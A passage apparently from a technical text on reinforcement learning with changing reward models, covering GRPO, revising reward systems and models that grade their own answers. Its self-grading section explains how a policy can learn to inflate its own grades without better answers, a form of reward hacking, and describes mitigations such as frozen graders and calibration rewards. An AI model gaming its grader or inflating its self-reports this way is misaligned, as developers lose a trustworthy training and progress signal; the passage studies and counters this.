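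A change in reward scale affects GRPO less because it compares scores only within a group. The supply of reliable labels therefore limits evaluator updates more than the change in scale does. For a similar reason, CORE can update its reward model before every generator step.

Frequent updates also risk introducing new errors while fixing old ones. Li and colleagues consider revising their EvoRS reward system only every five training steps. A revision can change the criteria, how they produce scores or how the scores combine. The system adopts a revision only if it corrects the errors that prompted it, keeps the rewards for answers without those errors, and preserves useful differences between answers to the same prompt. If no revision passes, the old version stays.

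A developer who wants both accurate rewards and a record of progress can use two evaluators. One is updated as the policy changes and supplies the reward. The other stays fixed and scores saved checkpoints. Because the fixed evaluator is not used in training, the policy is not directly rewarded for exploiting it, but that evaluator may still overrate new kinds of answer.

### Models that grade themselves

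The evaluator changes most directly with the policy when they are the same model. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself as a judge that scores answers against rubrics. How risky self-grading is depends on whether training also rewards the grades. Suppose a model writes an answer $y$ followed by a grade $g$, and the grade is its reward. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[g\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(g \mid x, y)\big]$$

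The first term makes answers with high grades more likely. The second makes high grades more likely for any answer, so the reward can rise without the answers improving.

Group normalisation doesn't prevent grades from rising when the answers aren't improving. If four equally good answers get grades of 6, 6, 8 and 8, their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and training makes an 8 more likely. This can continue until every answer gets a 10.

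Leaving the grade out of the update removes the second term. The policy can still learn to write answers that its own grading overrates, and each update may also change the grading, because the policy and the grader share the same weights. Grading with a frozen copy of the model keeps the grader fixed but leaves the usual risk of over-optimisation.

A developer can also train the grades to be accurate. The grade $g$ is now a stated probability that the answer is correct, and it can earn a separate reward of $-(g-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, a grade of 0.6 earns −0.24 on average and a grade of 1 earns −0.40, so exaggerating lowers the reward. This training requires reliable verdicts on whether at least some answers are correct, and accuracy learned on one kind of task may not carry over to another. The judge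 that Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated on maths answers had a calibration error of 0.048 on those answers and 0.142 on code.
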